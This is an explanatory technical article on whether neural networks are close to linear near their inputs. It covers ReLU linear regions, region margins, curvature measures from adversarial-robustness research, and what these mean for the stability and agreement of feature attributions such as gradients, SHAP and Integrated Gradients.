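# Local linearity of neural networks and the consistency of feature attributions

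## Linear functions, networks and feature attributions

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model computes its output from a list of numbers called input features, such as an applicant's income and debts or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. An attribution method gives each feature a score meant to show how much it mattered for that output, and the full list of scores is called an attribution. These methods are post hoc, which means they work on an already trained model without changing it.

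Feature attributions are popular. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) cites thirty-day download counts of over 350,000 for LIME and over six million for SHAP, two of the best-known methods. Despite this popularity, attributions are often inconsistent. Two nearly identical inputs can get very different scores, and two methods can score the same prediction differently. One might expect both problems to shrink if the model were linear. Neural networks are not linear overall, but they may be close to linear near any one input. Local linearity is how closely a network's output follows one linear function over a stated region around an input.

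### Why linear models are easy to explain

A linear function has the form f(x) = w·x + b. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results, then adds a constant b. (Strictly, this is an affine function, and "linear" means b = 0, but the constant has no effect on the slopes and the machine-learning literature mostly ignores the distinction.) For example, if f(x1, x2) = 3x1 + x2, raising x1 by one unit raises the output by 3, whatever the values of x1 and x2. The weights explain the function almost completely, which is why Schwarzschild and colleagues call linear models the "gold standard" of explainability.

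A deep network has no single weight for each feature. The usual substitute is the gradient ∇f(x), which lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input x. For a linear function, the gradient is w everywhere. For other functions, it varies with the input, and curvature is how fast it changes.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model of an image's score, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. They then approximated their image classifier near a particular image with a linear function whose weights were the gradient at that image. Computing these weights takes a single backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training. Plotting their sizes pixel by pixel shows where the classifier is sensitive. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes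 such a map as showing how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the class score, and reports that the maps only roughly match the regions a person would pick out.

The output is usually a logit, the classifier's raw score for one class before it converts its scores into probabilities. The conversion divides the exponential of one class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes, so a class can become more probable only because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the raw score when they generated images to represent a class. The conversion is also nonlinear, so a network with linear logits does not have linear probabilities. Some studies explain logits and others explain probabilities, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

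### How good the linear approximation is

Underneath the gradient lies the first-order approximation. For a small step d away from x,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d.

The right-hand side is linear in d. Using the gradient as an explanation means explaining this linear function in place of the network.

How much the swap costs depends on the curvature. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, so that moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by no more than βr. Then the approximation is off by at most

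(β/2)‖d‖²,

where ‖d‖ is the length of the step. Sébastien Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) has a short proof, which does not need the function to be convex. Walk in a straight line from x to x + d. The true change in f is the total of all the slopes along the way, whereas the approximation uses the starting slope throughout. At a fraction t of the way along, the gradient has drifted by at most βt‖d‖, and over a path of length ‖d‖ this contributes an error of at most βt‖d‖² per unit of t. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 produces the one half.

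With β = 2 and a step of length 0.1, the error of the linear approximation is at most 0.01, and halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter. The gradient can change by up to 0.2 over the same step, and halving the step only halves that bound. So a network's output can be nearly linear over a region where its gradient, and any attribution computed from it, still changes noticeably.

The function 0.001·sin(1000x) stays within 0.001 of zero, so it looks almost flat, but its slope varies between −1 and 1. (This is consistent with the bound, since β is 1,000 here.) A close linear fit to a function's output therefore does not show that its gradient is nearly constant.

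### ReLU networks and a small example

The error bound assumes that the gradient changes continuously, which is not true of many neural networks. These networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise.

A network of such units is piecewise linear. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) point out that fixing which units are on and which are off leaves a linear model. This holds for fully connected networks and for common convolutional, recurrent and residual designs. A linear region is a set of inputs on which the network is one linear function. Within a region, the gradient is constant and the first-order approximation is exact for any step that stays inside. The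 gradient jumps at the edge between two regions with different slopes, so no finite β holds across that edge.

A network with two features and one ReLU is enough to see the effect:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·max(0, x2 − 0.5).

The unit switches on when x2 passes 0.5. Below that value f is x1, with gradient (1, 0). Above it, f is x1 + 3x2 − 1.5, with gradient (1, 3). The inputs A = (0.5, 0.45) and B = (0.5, 0.6) lie on either side of this threshold. Going by the gradient, x1 is the only feature that matters at A, while x2 matters three times as much as x1 at B, so a change of 0.15 in x2 reverses the ranking.

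The approximation made at A also fails at B. It predicts an output of 0.5, and the true output is 0.8. Moving the two points closer together shrinks that error but does nothing for the gradient. Between (0.5, 0.499) and (0.5, 0.501) the output rises by only 0.003, and the gradient makes the same full jump from (1, 0) to (1, 3). (Exactly at 0.5 the gradient does not exist, and software fills in a value by convention.)

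Both gradients are correct. The scores change because the network responds differently on the two sides of 0.5, so an attribution that stayed the same from A to B would have to measure something other than the local slope.

### Stability

Stability is the similarity of one method's attributions for nearby inputs to the same network. The plain gradient is unstable between A and B. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant nearby. They reasoned that only then can a user rely on it to predict what the model will do with a slightly different input.

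They illustrated the problem with two classifiers on an artificial dataset with two features: a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, and a two-layer neural network. LIME and SHAP gave steady scores on the linear classifier. On the network, their scores varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs, and the two methods often contradicted each other. This result is consistent with the idea that linearity makes attributions more consistent, but it comes from a single toy problem, and the two models differ in more than their linearity.

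Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were less certain what an explanation should do when the model itself is erratic. Someone debugging the model probably wants to see its sensitivity to background noise, but someone trying to understand what it models would rather have an explanation that leaves the noise out.

Stability of attributions also differs from robustness to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that flip the prediction. Lee and colleagues stress that a stable gradient can be large or small. For example, the gradient of f(x) = 1000x is constant, but any change to the input changes the output by 1000 times as much.

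### Agreement

Agreement is how similar different methods' attributions are for the same input and network. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 (84%) often found that the methods disagreed. The sample was small and made up of regular users, so the 84% may not apply to people who use these tools less often.

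Most participants judged disagreement by whether two methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. Of the 25 participants, 24 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

Feature attribution methods measure different quantities. A slope-type attribution scores how fast the output changes with a feature, and the plain gradient is the simplest case. A contribution-type attribution scores how much a feature contributes to the output relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the features being absent. The baseline is often all zeros or an average input, and the choice can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f(x1, x2)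 = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, a contribution-type method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, splits the credit evenly between x1 and x2 if the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is (1, 0), it gives all the credit to x2, which is also correct because the input is being compared with a different baseline.

The small ReLU network shows that stability and agreement do not always occur together. Here are three attributions for A and B. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of (0, 0).

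| Input | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.5, 0.45) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| B = (0.5, 0.6) | 0.8 | (1, 3) | (0.5, 1.8) | (0.5, 0.3) |

The first two methods agree with each other on the feature ranking at A and at B, but neither is stable, because their rankings flip between the two inputs. Integrated Gradients ranks x1 first at both inputs, because five-sixths of its path to B runs through the region where x2 has no effect. It is the most stable of the three in this example, but it disagrees with the other two at B.

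Linearity makes attributions stable, because the gradient of a linear function is constant and contribution-type scores can change only in proportion to the features themselves. It also makes several methods agree. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona and colleagues showed that gradient times input, occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT coincide on a linear model when the baseline is zero. The last two are contribution-type methods, like the others, but pass the output back through the layers. Occlusion, for example, sets one feature to zero and records the drop in the output. On a linear function every other term cancels, so the drop is the feature's weight times its value, which is also its gradient times its input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) extends the idea to functions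 that are only roughly linear. Any method that meets a few common axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder that depends on how linear the model is.

Even when a function is exactly linear, slopes and contributions can rank its features in opposite orders. For the earlier function f(x1, x2) = 3x1 + x2 at the input (0.1, 1), the slopes are 3 and 1, which puts x1 first. The contributions from a zero baseline are 0.3 and 1, which puts x2 first. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested on trained networks whether linearity by itself makes attribution methods agree more, and rejected the hypothesis.

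### Other meanings of consistency

The literature also uses "consistency" in other senses. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for whether a method gives the same scores on repeated runs for the same input and network. Methods that involve random sampling can give different scores, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a refused loan for which two runs of SHAP had no top-three feature in common. Retraining can also change attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions shift when a network of the same design is trained from another random seed, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares attributions across models that predict the same class for the same input. Linearity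 around an input does not prevent either kind of variation, because a sampling method can give noisy estimates even for a perfectly linear model, and two equally accurate linear models can have different weights.

The hope that linearity will help with stability and agreement raises three questions. Are trained networks close to linear around their inputs? Where they are, does that make attributions stable? Does it make different methods agree?

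## How large the exactly linear regions of a ReLU network are

A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small enough region around almost every input. A short formula gives the distance from the input to the edge of its linear region, and in ordinary trained networks that distance is tiny.

### Activation patterns

For a given input, each hidden unit (a unit between the input and output) is either on or off. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern.

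A fixed activation pattern makes the network linear because it turns each max(0, z) into multiplication by 1 or 0. The first layer's z values are linear in the input, so its outputs are linear too, and so are the outputs of each later layer, up to the logits.

Since z is linear, requiring a unit to be on or off restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions). The inputs that share a pattern satisfy one such condition per hidden unit, so they form a convex polyhedron. If two inputs have the same pattern, convexity means that every input on the line segment between them does too, so checking the two ends is enough to show that the network is linear between them.

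Hanin and Rolnick (2019) describe the boundaries between regions in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a single hyperplane. A later-layer unit switches along a surface that is flat inside each region of the earlier layers but can bend where it meets an earlier unit's boundary. They also note that neighbouring patterns sometimes produce the same linear function, for instance when a whole layer is off and nothing before it can affect the output. This is uncommon for typical weights, so the number of patterns is usually close to the number of different linear pieces.

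### The region margin

The region margin is the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its linear region. To derive it, take one hidden unit with value z at the input x, and let ∇z be the gradient of that value with respect to the input. While the pattern stays the same, a step d changes the unit's value by ∇z·d, which is at most ‖∇z‖‖d‖ in size. The unit switches when its value reaches zero, so the change has to be |z|. The shortest step that achieves this runs along the gradient, or directly against it, and has length |z|/‖∇z‖. The region ends where the first unit switches:

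region margin = min over hidden units of |z|/‖∇z‖.

For a unit deep in the network, the linear formula for z holds only inside the current region, so |z|/‖∇z‖ may not be the true distance to where that unit switches. The minimum over all units is still the correct distance to the region's nearest edge, because every formula holds until the first unit switches.

In the earlier example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·max(0, x2 − 0.5), the only hidden unit has z = x2 − 0.5. Its gradient is (0, 1), which has length 1, so the margin equals |z|. At A = (0.5, 0.45), z is −0.05 and the margin is 0.05. At B = (0.5, 0.6), z is 0.1 and the margin is 0.1. Any step from A shorter than 0.05 leaves the network's gradient at (1, 0). The margin is the worst case over all directions, so some much longer steps also leave the gradient unchanged. For example, changing x1 alone never switches the unit.

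Using the formula requires the gradient of every hidden unit, and ordinary backpropagation needs a separate backward pass for each one. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues run x through the network once and record its activation pattern. They then copy the network, keeping the weights but replacing each ReLU with a fixed multiplier of 1 or 0 from the recorded pattern, which makes the copy linear everywhere. An input of all zeros gives every unit's constant term. An input with a 1 for feature k and zeros elsewhere gives the constant plus the slope for feature k, so subtracting the constant leaves the slope.

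With D features, this takes D + 1 forward passes, and a graphics processor can run them in parallel. At B, for example, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give z = −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The second and third values differ from the first by 0 and 1, so the gradient is (0, 1).

Lee and colleagues timed training steps that needed all of these gradients and found their method about 12 times as fast as backpropagation. The amount of computation still grows with the number of features. For colour photographs with about 270,000 values each, they sampled nearby images instead of computing exact margins.

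### Margins in an ordinary network

In 2019, Lee and colleagues measured the margins of a conventionally trained network on MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had four hidden layers of 300 units and classified 98% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Each test image lay in a different linear region.

The median margin was about 0.0006. A quarter of the images had margins of about 0.0003 or less, and the largest margin in the test set was 0.0091. These are straight-line (l2) distances over all 784 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

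The smallest change to a single pixel that reaches the edge of the region had a median of 0.0053 across the test images. One grey level in a standard image file is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so for half of the images, changing the right pixel by less than one and a half grey levels was enough to reach the edge.

### Worst-case and typical region counts

Deep networks can in theory have a very large number of linear regions, which might explain why the regions are so small. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N activation patterns, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) showed that the largest achievable number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

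Their construction works like folding paper. A group of p units in one layer can compute a zigzag function that maps each of p neighbouring intervals onto the interval from 0 to 1. Anything the next layer computes on that interval is then repeated p times in the original input space, and each further layer multiplies the number of copies. With two input features, a single layer of 24 units can produce at most 301 regions, while three layers of eight units can, by their formula, produce at least 9,472.

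Networks with random starting weights have far fewer regions than this. Hanin and Rolnick estimate the average number at roughly N^D/D!, regardless of depth, when the number of units N is much larger than the number of features D. For 24 units and two features, that is 288. Along a straight line through the input space, a new region begins each time some unit's z crosses zero. For one unit to cross many times, its z has to swing back and forth around zero, which takes very steep or carefully coordinated slopes. Random weights rarely produce either, so each unit adds only a few crossings. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023) extended this kind of result to piecewise linear activation functions in general.

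Training could in principle find the coordinated slopes, but it doesn't seem to. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick counted about 40,000 regions in a two-dimensional slice through the input space of an MNIST network with 192 hidden units, which is close to 192 squared. In their work on activation patterns, they also made networks memorise random labels, which should reward having many regions, but the count rose only slightly. Montúfar and colleagues had noted that a network with very many regions keeps them under small enough changes to its weights, so such networks are not isolated cases. The changes may have to be very small, though, since most of a zigzag network's regions disappeared when Hanin and Rolnick added modest noise to its weights.

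A network's regions can be small even when it has far fewer of them than the maximum. In the same MNIST experiments, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance to the nearest edge stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. With N = 1,200 hidden units, as in the network that Lee and colleagues used, this would be 0.0003 to 0.0013, a range that includes their median of 0.0006. The match is only rough, since one figure is an average and the other a median, and the two teams may have scaled their pixels differently. Bigger networks would have even smaller margins if this pattern continues, but these experiments covered only small, fully connected networks on one easy dataset.

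### How the regions move during training

Hanin and Rolnick saw the regions around their sample points grow early in training and then shrink. Later researchers trained networks for longer and found another phase.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the density of edges around data points during training. ("Grokking" is improvement long after a network has fitted its training data.) They placed a small frame of points around each input, usually at a distance of 0.005, and counted the hidden units that switched somewhere within the frame. The density often fell at first, then rose until the network fitted its training data, then fell again. In a small MNIST network, this last fall began after about 10,000 training steps. Hanin and Rolnick trained for 20 passes through MNIST, or roughly 9,000 steps, so they may have stopped just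 before this last fall, although the two set-ups differ in other ways.

Exact plots of two-dimensional slices showed that the edges of the linear regions moved away from the training images and gathered along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration, and also found signs of it in convolutional networks and a small language model. Some of their networks used GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and so had no exactly linear regions. For those networks, the count only indicates where the units bend most.

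Region migration does not happen in every network, so a network that trains for longer does not necessarily become more linear around its data. Batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each unit's values using averages over a batch of inputs, pulls the edges towards the data. With it, the late fall in density was weaker, and in a network trained on the full ImageNet photograph collection the density kept rising.

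In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) defined the density precisely. They add small random noise to each unit's constant term and calculate the average amount of edge between linear regions that falls near the data. A unit contributes most when its gradient is large and its value z is close to zero, which also makes |z|/‖∇z‖ small. They reproduced the late fall in density on MNIST and found that stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, was usually associated with a lower density. Neither team fully explains the training dynamics, and Humayun and colleagues say they do not know why the migration comes so late.

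Research in 2026 has mostly refined the measurements. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) compares class boundaries with a benchmark calculated for random initial weights. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the distance between a layer's internal values and the point where each unit switches. Layers stretch and shrink distances, so a large distance inside the network can correspond to a small change in the input, and this measure is therefore not a region margin.

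### Why small regions do not rule out approximate linearity

Most attribution methods depend on the network's behavior well outside the linear region that contains the input. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel moves an MNIST image by about 2.8, which is over 4,000 times the median margin that Lee and colleagues measured. Integrated Gradients with an all-black baseline follows a path about 9 units long for a typical MNIST image. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along such lines, through the all-black image and a training image, and found about as many regions as the network had hidden units.

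The margin makes a region seem smaller than it is, because it measures only the distance to the nearest boundary. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given unit's gradient, so the distance to that unit's boundary in a random direction is typically tens of times the shortest distance. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) accordingly describes regions by their volume and elongation as well as their number of boundaries. Even so, with a margin of 0.0006, the distance in a random direction is typically only a few hundredths.

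How much the gradient changes between regions matters more than how large the regions are. For example, a function of one feature might have a slope of 1 at zero and include 1,000 ReLUs that switch on at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, each raising the slope by 0.0001. The regions in between are only 0.001 wide, yet the slope rises only from 1 to 1.1 over the whole interval. The two-feature example network has a single edge, but crossing it changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (1, 3). Counting regions or measuring margins would make the nearly straight function look less linear than this network.

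Some evidence suggests that trained networks have many of these mild edges. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compared the gradient at test inputs with the gradients in surrounding regions, searching up to 0.2 away in directions related to the decision boundaries. The gradients pointed in similar directions, though the comparison covered only the directions searched and used cosine similarity, which ignores differences in length. Since 0.2 is hundreds of times the median margin in the MNIST network, a gradient can apparently keep roughly the same direction across many edges. Measuring how nearly linear a network is over such distances requires comparing its outputs or slopes directly.

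## Measuring approximate linearity over a region

Researchers measure how nearly linear a network is over a region by sampling its outputs or gradients there and checking how far they depart from those of a linear function. There are several ways to do this, and the same network can look nearly linear by one measure and far from linear by another.

Most of the measures come from work on adversarial examples, where researchers usually study the loss instead of a logit. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and for a classifier it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. In the formulas below, f can be either a logit or the loss.

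### Linear fit on a plane through three data points

The simplest approach is to fit a linear function and see how much it misses. Schwarzschild and colleagues take three random points from the test set and mix them in varying proportions, which gives a flat two-dimensional slice through the input space. They compute one logit across the slice and fit a linear regression g to the values. The measure is the mean absolute error,

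average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the points of the slice,

and they repeat it for ten random slices. It needs one forward pass per point and no gradients, so it works for any model.

Three test points are usually far apart, so this measures linearity across the dataset more than local linearity around one input. Only the corners of the slice are real inputs, and every other point is a blend of the three. A blend of three rows from a table of house prices may still be plausible, but a blend of three photographs looks like a multiple exposure. Each slice also covers only two directions, and the datasets that Schwarzschild and colleagues used have six or seven features, so at least four directions are left untested.

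### Worst first-order error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, stay close to one input x and test the first-order approximation there. They let every feature change by up to ε and look for the step d at which the approximation is furthest off:

γ(ε, x) = max |f(x + d) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·d|, over all steps d with every |dᵢ| ≤ ε.

For small photographs they set ε to 8/255, so each colour value can move by eight grey levels.

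Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so the researchers estimate it by changing d in 50 small steps, each chosen to increase the error, and pulling d back whenever it exceeds the limit. This takes about 50 forward and backward passes per input, and the search can miss the worst d, so the true maximum may be larger than reported. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses less computation by checking the error at only one d, which moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

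The measure is useful for studying attacks because, for every allowed step,

|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ |∇f(x)·d| + γ(ε, x).

If γ is small, the gradient alone is enough to predict roughly how far an attack can raise the loss.

### Deviation from a chord

A linear function takes the halfway value at the halfway point. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, turn this property into a measure that needs no gradients. They draw two random points a and b near the input and a random fraction t between 0 and 1. They then compare the output partway between the points with the chord, the straight line joining the two outputs:

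|f((1 − t)a + tb) − (1 − t)f(a) − t·f(b)|.

The measure is the average over many draws, and each draw takes three forward passes.

For a smooth function, the deviation is roughly t(1 − t)/2 times the second derivative along the line from a to b, times the squared distance between them. Measuring it therefore gives an estimate of curvature without computing second derivatives. However, random lines tend to miss the directions in which a function curves most. An image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs, has 3,072 colour values. If a function of those values curved in only one direction, its second derivative along a random line would be, on average, 1/3,072 of its second derivative in that direction.

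### Cosine between nearby gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compare slopes directly. They add random noise d of up to ε per feature and compute the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

∇f(x)·∇f(x + d) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(x + d)‖).

The average cosine is 1 if the gradient always points in the same direction and about 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Each comparison requires two gradient computations. The cosine ignores length, so it is still 1 if the gradient doubles in length without changing direction.

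They used it to study a sudden failure in adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to raise its loss. A fast version alters each input in one large step instead of several small ones. When a CIFAR-10 network was trained this way, its average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data, and its accuracy under a stronger attack fell from 40% to zero at the same time.

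In a tiny network with four filters, the same failure was traced to one filter. It had become an edge detector that amplified pixel noise, so slight noise switched many of its ReLUs. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. Apparently, a few sensitive units can make a network's gradient unstable.

Penalising the chord measure during training takes much less compute than penalising the cosine, because the cosine penalty requires differentiating through a gradient. Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed the same short training run at 5.1 minutes without a penalty, 6.3 with the chord penalty and 15.9 with the cosine penalty.

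### Normalised curvature

The Hessian ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, and its spectral norm ‖∇²f(x)‖ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes at x, over all directions. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, divide it by the length of the gradient:

C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖.

(They add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A short step d changes the gradient by at most about C‖d‖ times the gradient's length. With C = 10, a step of length 0.01 changes it by up to about 10%. The error of the first-order approximation is at most about C‖d‖/2 times ‖∇f‖‖d‖, the largest change in output the gradient can predict for a step of that length.

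For a 224 × 224 colour image, the Hessian has over 22 billion entries. Researchers avoid writing it out by using power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the direction of strongest curvature. Each multiplication takes roughly as much computation as a few gradients.

The result describes a single point. To cover a whole region, we would need a limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere in it, like the β in the earlier error bound. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) notes that such limits are generally intractable for deep networks. They are easier to derive for very simple models. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives one for a single layer, where the change in the gradient is at most the product of the activation function's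 largest second derivative, the squared length of the weights, and the distance moved.

ReLU networks need special treatment because the Hessian of a piecewise linear logit is zero at almost every input and undefined at the edges between regions. If we applied the definition of C literally, C would be zero for every ReLU network with a nonzero gradient, no matter how sharply the gradient jumps at the edges.

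One remedy is to smooth the units. Srinivas and colleagues replace max(0, z) with the softplus function log(1 + exp(kz))/k, which bends gradually around zero, and set k to 1,000 to stay close to a ReLU. Its second derivative peaks at k/4, or 250, in a narrow band around zero. A larger k makes the peak taller and the band narrower, so the measured curvature depends partly on k. The other remedy is to compute gradients at two points a distance h apart and divide their difference by h. The result reflects any edges between the points, but it also depends on h.

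### How the measures differ

| Measure | Region | Directions | Inputs tested | Effect of halving f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane-fit error | Between three data points | Two, set by the data | Blends of real inputs | Halves |
| Worst first-order error | Within ε per feature | Worst found | Input plus chosen noise | Halves |
| Chord deviation | Within ε per feature | Random | Input plus random noise | Halves |
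| Gradient cosine | Within ε per feature | Random | Input plus random noise | None |
| Normalised curvature | One point | Worst | The input itself | None |

A limit of ε per feature still allows long steps when there are many features. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of 1.7, thousands of times the median region margin in the MNIST network described earlier. The noise is hard to see, but a camera would not normally produce it, so these measures partly test the network on inputs it will rarely receive.

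The error of a first-order approximation depends on the direction of a step as well as its length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fixed the largest change to any colour value at 8/255 and set varying fractions of the changes to zero. The error depended heavily on the straight-line length of the step. It was also much larger for steps that followed the sign of the gradient than for random steps, in both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. A network that is close to linear along random steps can therefore be far from linear in the directions that an attacker would choose.

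### Output scale

If a logit takes the values 0, 0 and 6 at three evenly spaced inputs, the best-fitting line gives −1, 2 and 5, with errors of 1, 2 and 1 and a mean absolute error of 4/3. Halving the logit to 0, 0 and 3 changes the line's values to −0.5, 1 and 2.5 and halves the mean absolute error to 2/3.

By this measure the second function is twice as close to linear, although it has the same shape. Halving every logit leaves the predicted class unchanged and halves every gradient, so the ranking of the features stays the same.

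R², the share of the output's variance that the linear fit accounts for, avoids the problem. The squared errors sum to 6 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and the squared deviations from the mean sum to 24 and 6. R² is therefore 1 − 6/24 = 0.75 in the first case and 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75 in the second. However, R² can be low for a function that barely varies, even though the errors are tiny.

The distinction matters when researchers compare networks with different output scales. Weight decay can shrink the weights in every layer, and these reductions multiply. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers and no bias terms, making every weight 16% smaller halves the logits. A drop in absolute fit error under weight decay could therefore come from smaller outputs, more linear outputs, or both.

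Rescaling f does not change its normalised curvature C, but if f is the loss, rescaling the logits does. For example, a two-class model might apply a sigmoid to a linear logit w·x to get the probability p of the correct class. The loss −log p then has a gradient of length (1 − p)‖w‖ and a Hessian of norm p(1 − p)‖w‖², so C = p‖w‖. If ‖w‖ = 20 and the model confidently predicts the correct class, C is close to 20 even though the logit has no curvature. Halving the logit would reduce C to about 10, as long as the prediction stayed confident.

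Srinivas and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss because different logits can give the same predictions. Adding the same function to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the probabilities. But the loss's curvature is only indirect evidence about attributions that explain a logit.

### Linear outputs with unstable gradients

Rescaling does not help when a function's outputs are nearly linear but its gradient is unstable, as with 0.001·sin(1000x) earlier. A similar function shows which of the measures detect this:

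f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x).

The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, and a linear fit over the interval from 0 to 1 has an R² above 0.999. But the function's slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. Someone reading the gradient as an explanation would often conclude that increasing x lowers the output, even though any sizeable increase in x raises it.

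The chord deviation is never more than 0.02, so that measure does not detect the problem either. The worst first-order error does, because the slope of 11 at x = 0 predicts a rise of 1.1 over a step of 0.1, while the true rise is about 0.095. Normalised curvature depends on the point at which it is evaluated. It is zero at x = 0, where the second derivative is zero, and 10,000 at a point only 0.0016 away.

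Stable gradients guarantee nearly linear outputs. If the gradient stays within a distance g of its value at x throughout a region, the first-order error after a step of length r from x is at most g·r. The reverse does not hold, so a good score on the plane-fit or chord measure does not guarantee on its own that gradient attributions will be stable.

### Values in trained networks

Qin and colleagues measured the worst first-order error of the loss on CIFAR-10 training images at ε = 8/255. It was around 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 for those trained against attacks of four or more. For comparison, random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The two groups had similar accuracy on unaltered images, about 84% and 87%, but under a strong attack the first group's accuracy was zero and the second's was about 46%.

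Srinivas and colleagues report an average normalised curvature of 271 for an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They found that gradient and Hessian norms were over ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the normalised curvature differed by only 2.5%. They do not explain why. A likely reason is that the network has already fitted the training images, so the loss on them is close to zero, which shrinks both norms together.

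Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured a much larger classifier, a Swin Transformer, on ImageNet photographs. Its units are smooth, so its Hessian needs no special treatment. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with training that penalizes the size of the gradient. The figures below are averages for the loss, and the chord deviation is squared, with ε = 4/255.

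| Training | Accuracy | Gradient length | Squared chord deviation | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 28.7 | 0.0036 | about 10,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 0.31 | 0.000019 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 0.31 | 0.0000082 | 2.17 |

Output scale, rather than greater linearity, could explain the smaller chord deviations in the last two networks. The gradient is about 93 times shorter in those networks. Dividing the loss by 93 would cut the squared deviation by a factor of about 8,600, which is more than the factor of about 430 observed under adversarial training.

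The normalised curvature is better evidence because it divides out the gradient's length, and it still fell by a factor of several thousand. Part of that fall may reflect smaller logits. The average for the ordinary network is imprecise, because the standard deviation across images is ten times the average and a few extreme images probably account for most of it.

### The radius at which networks are approximately linear

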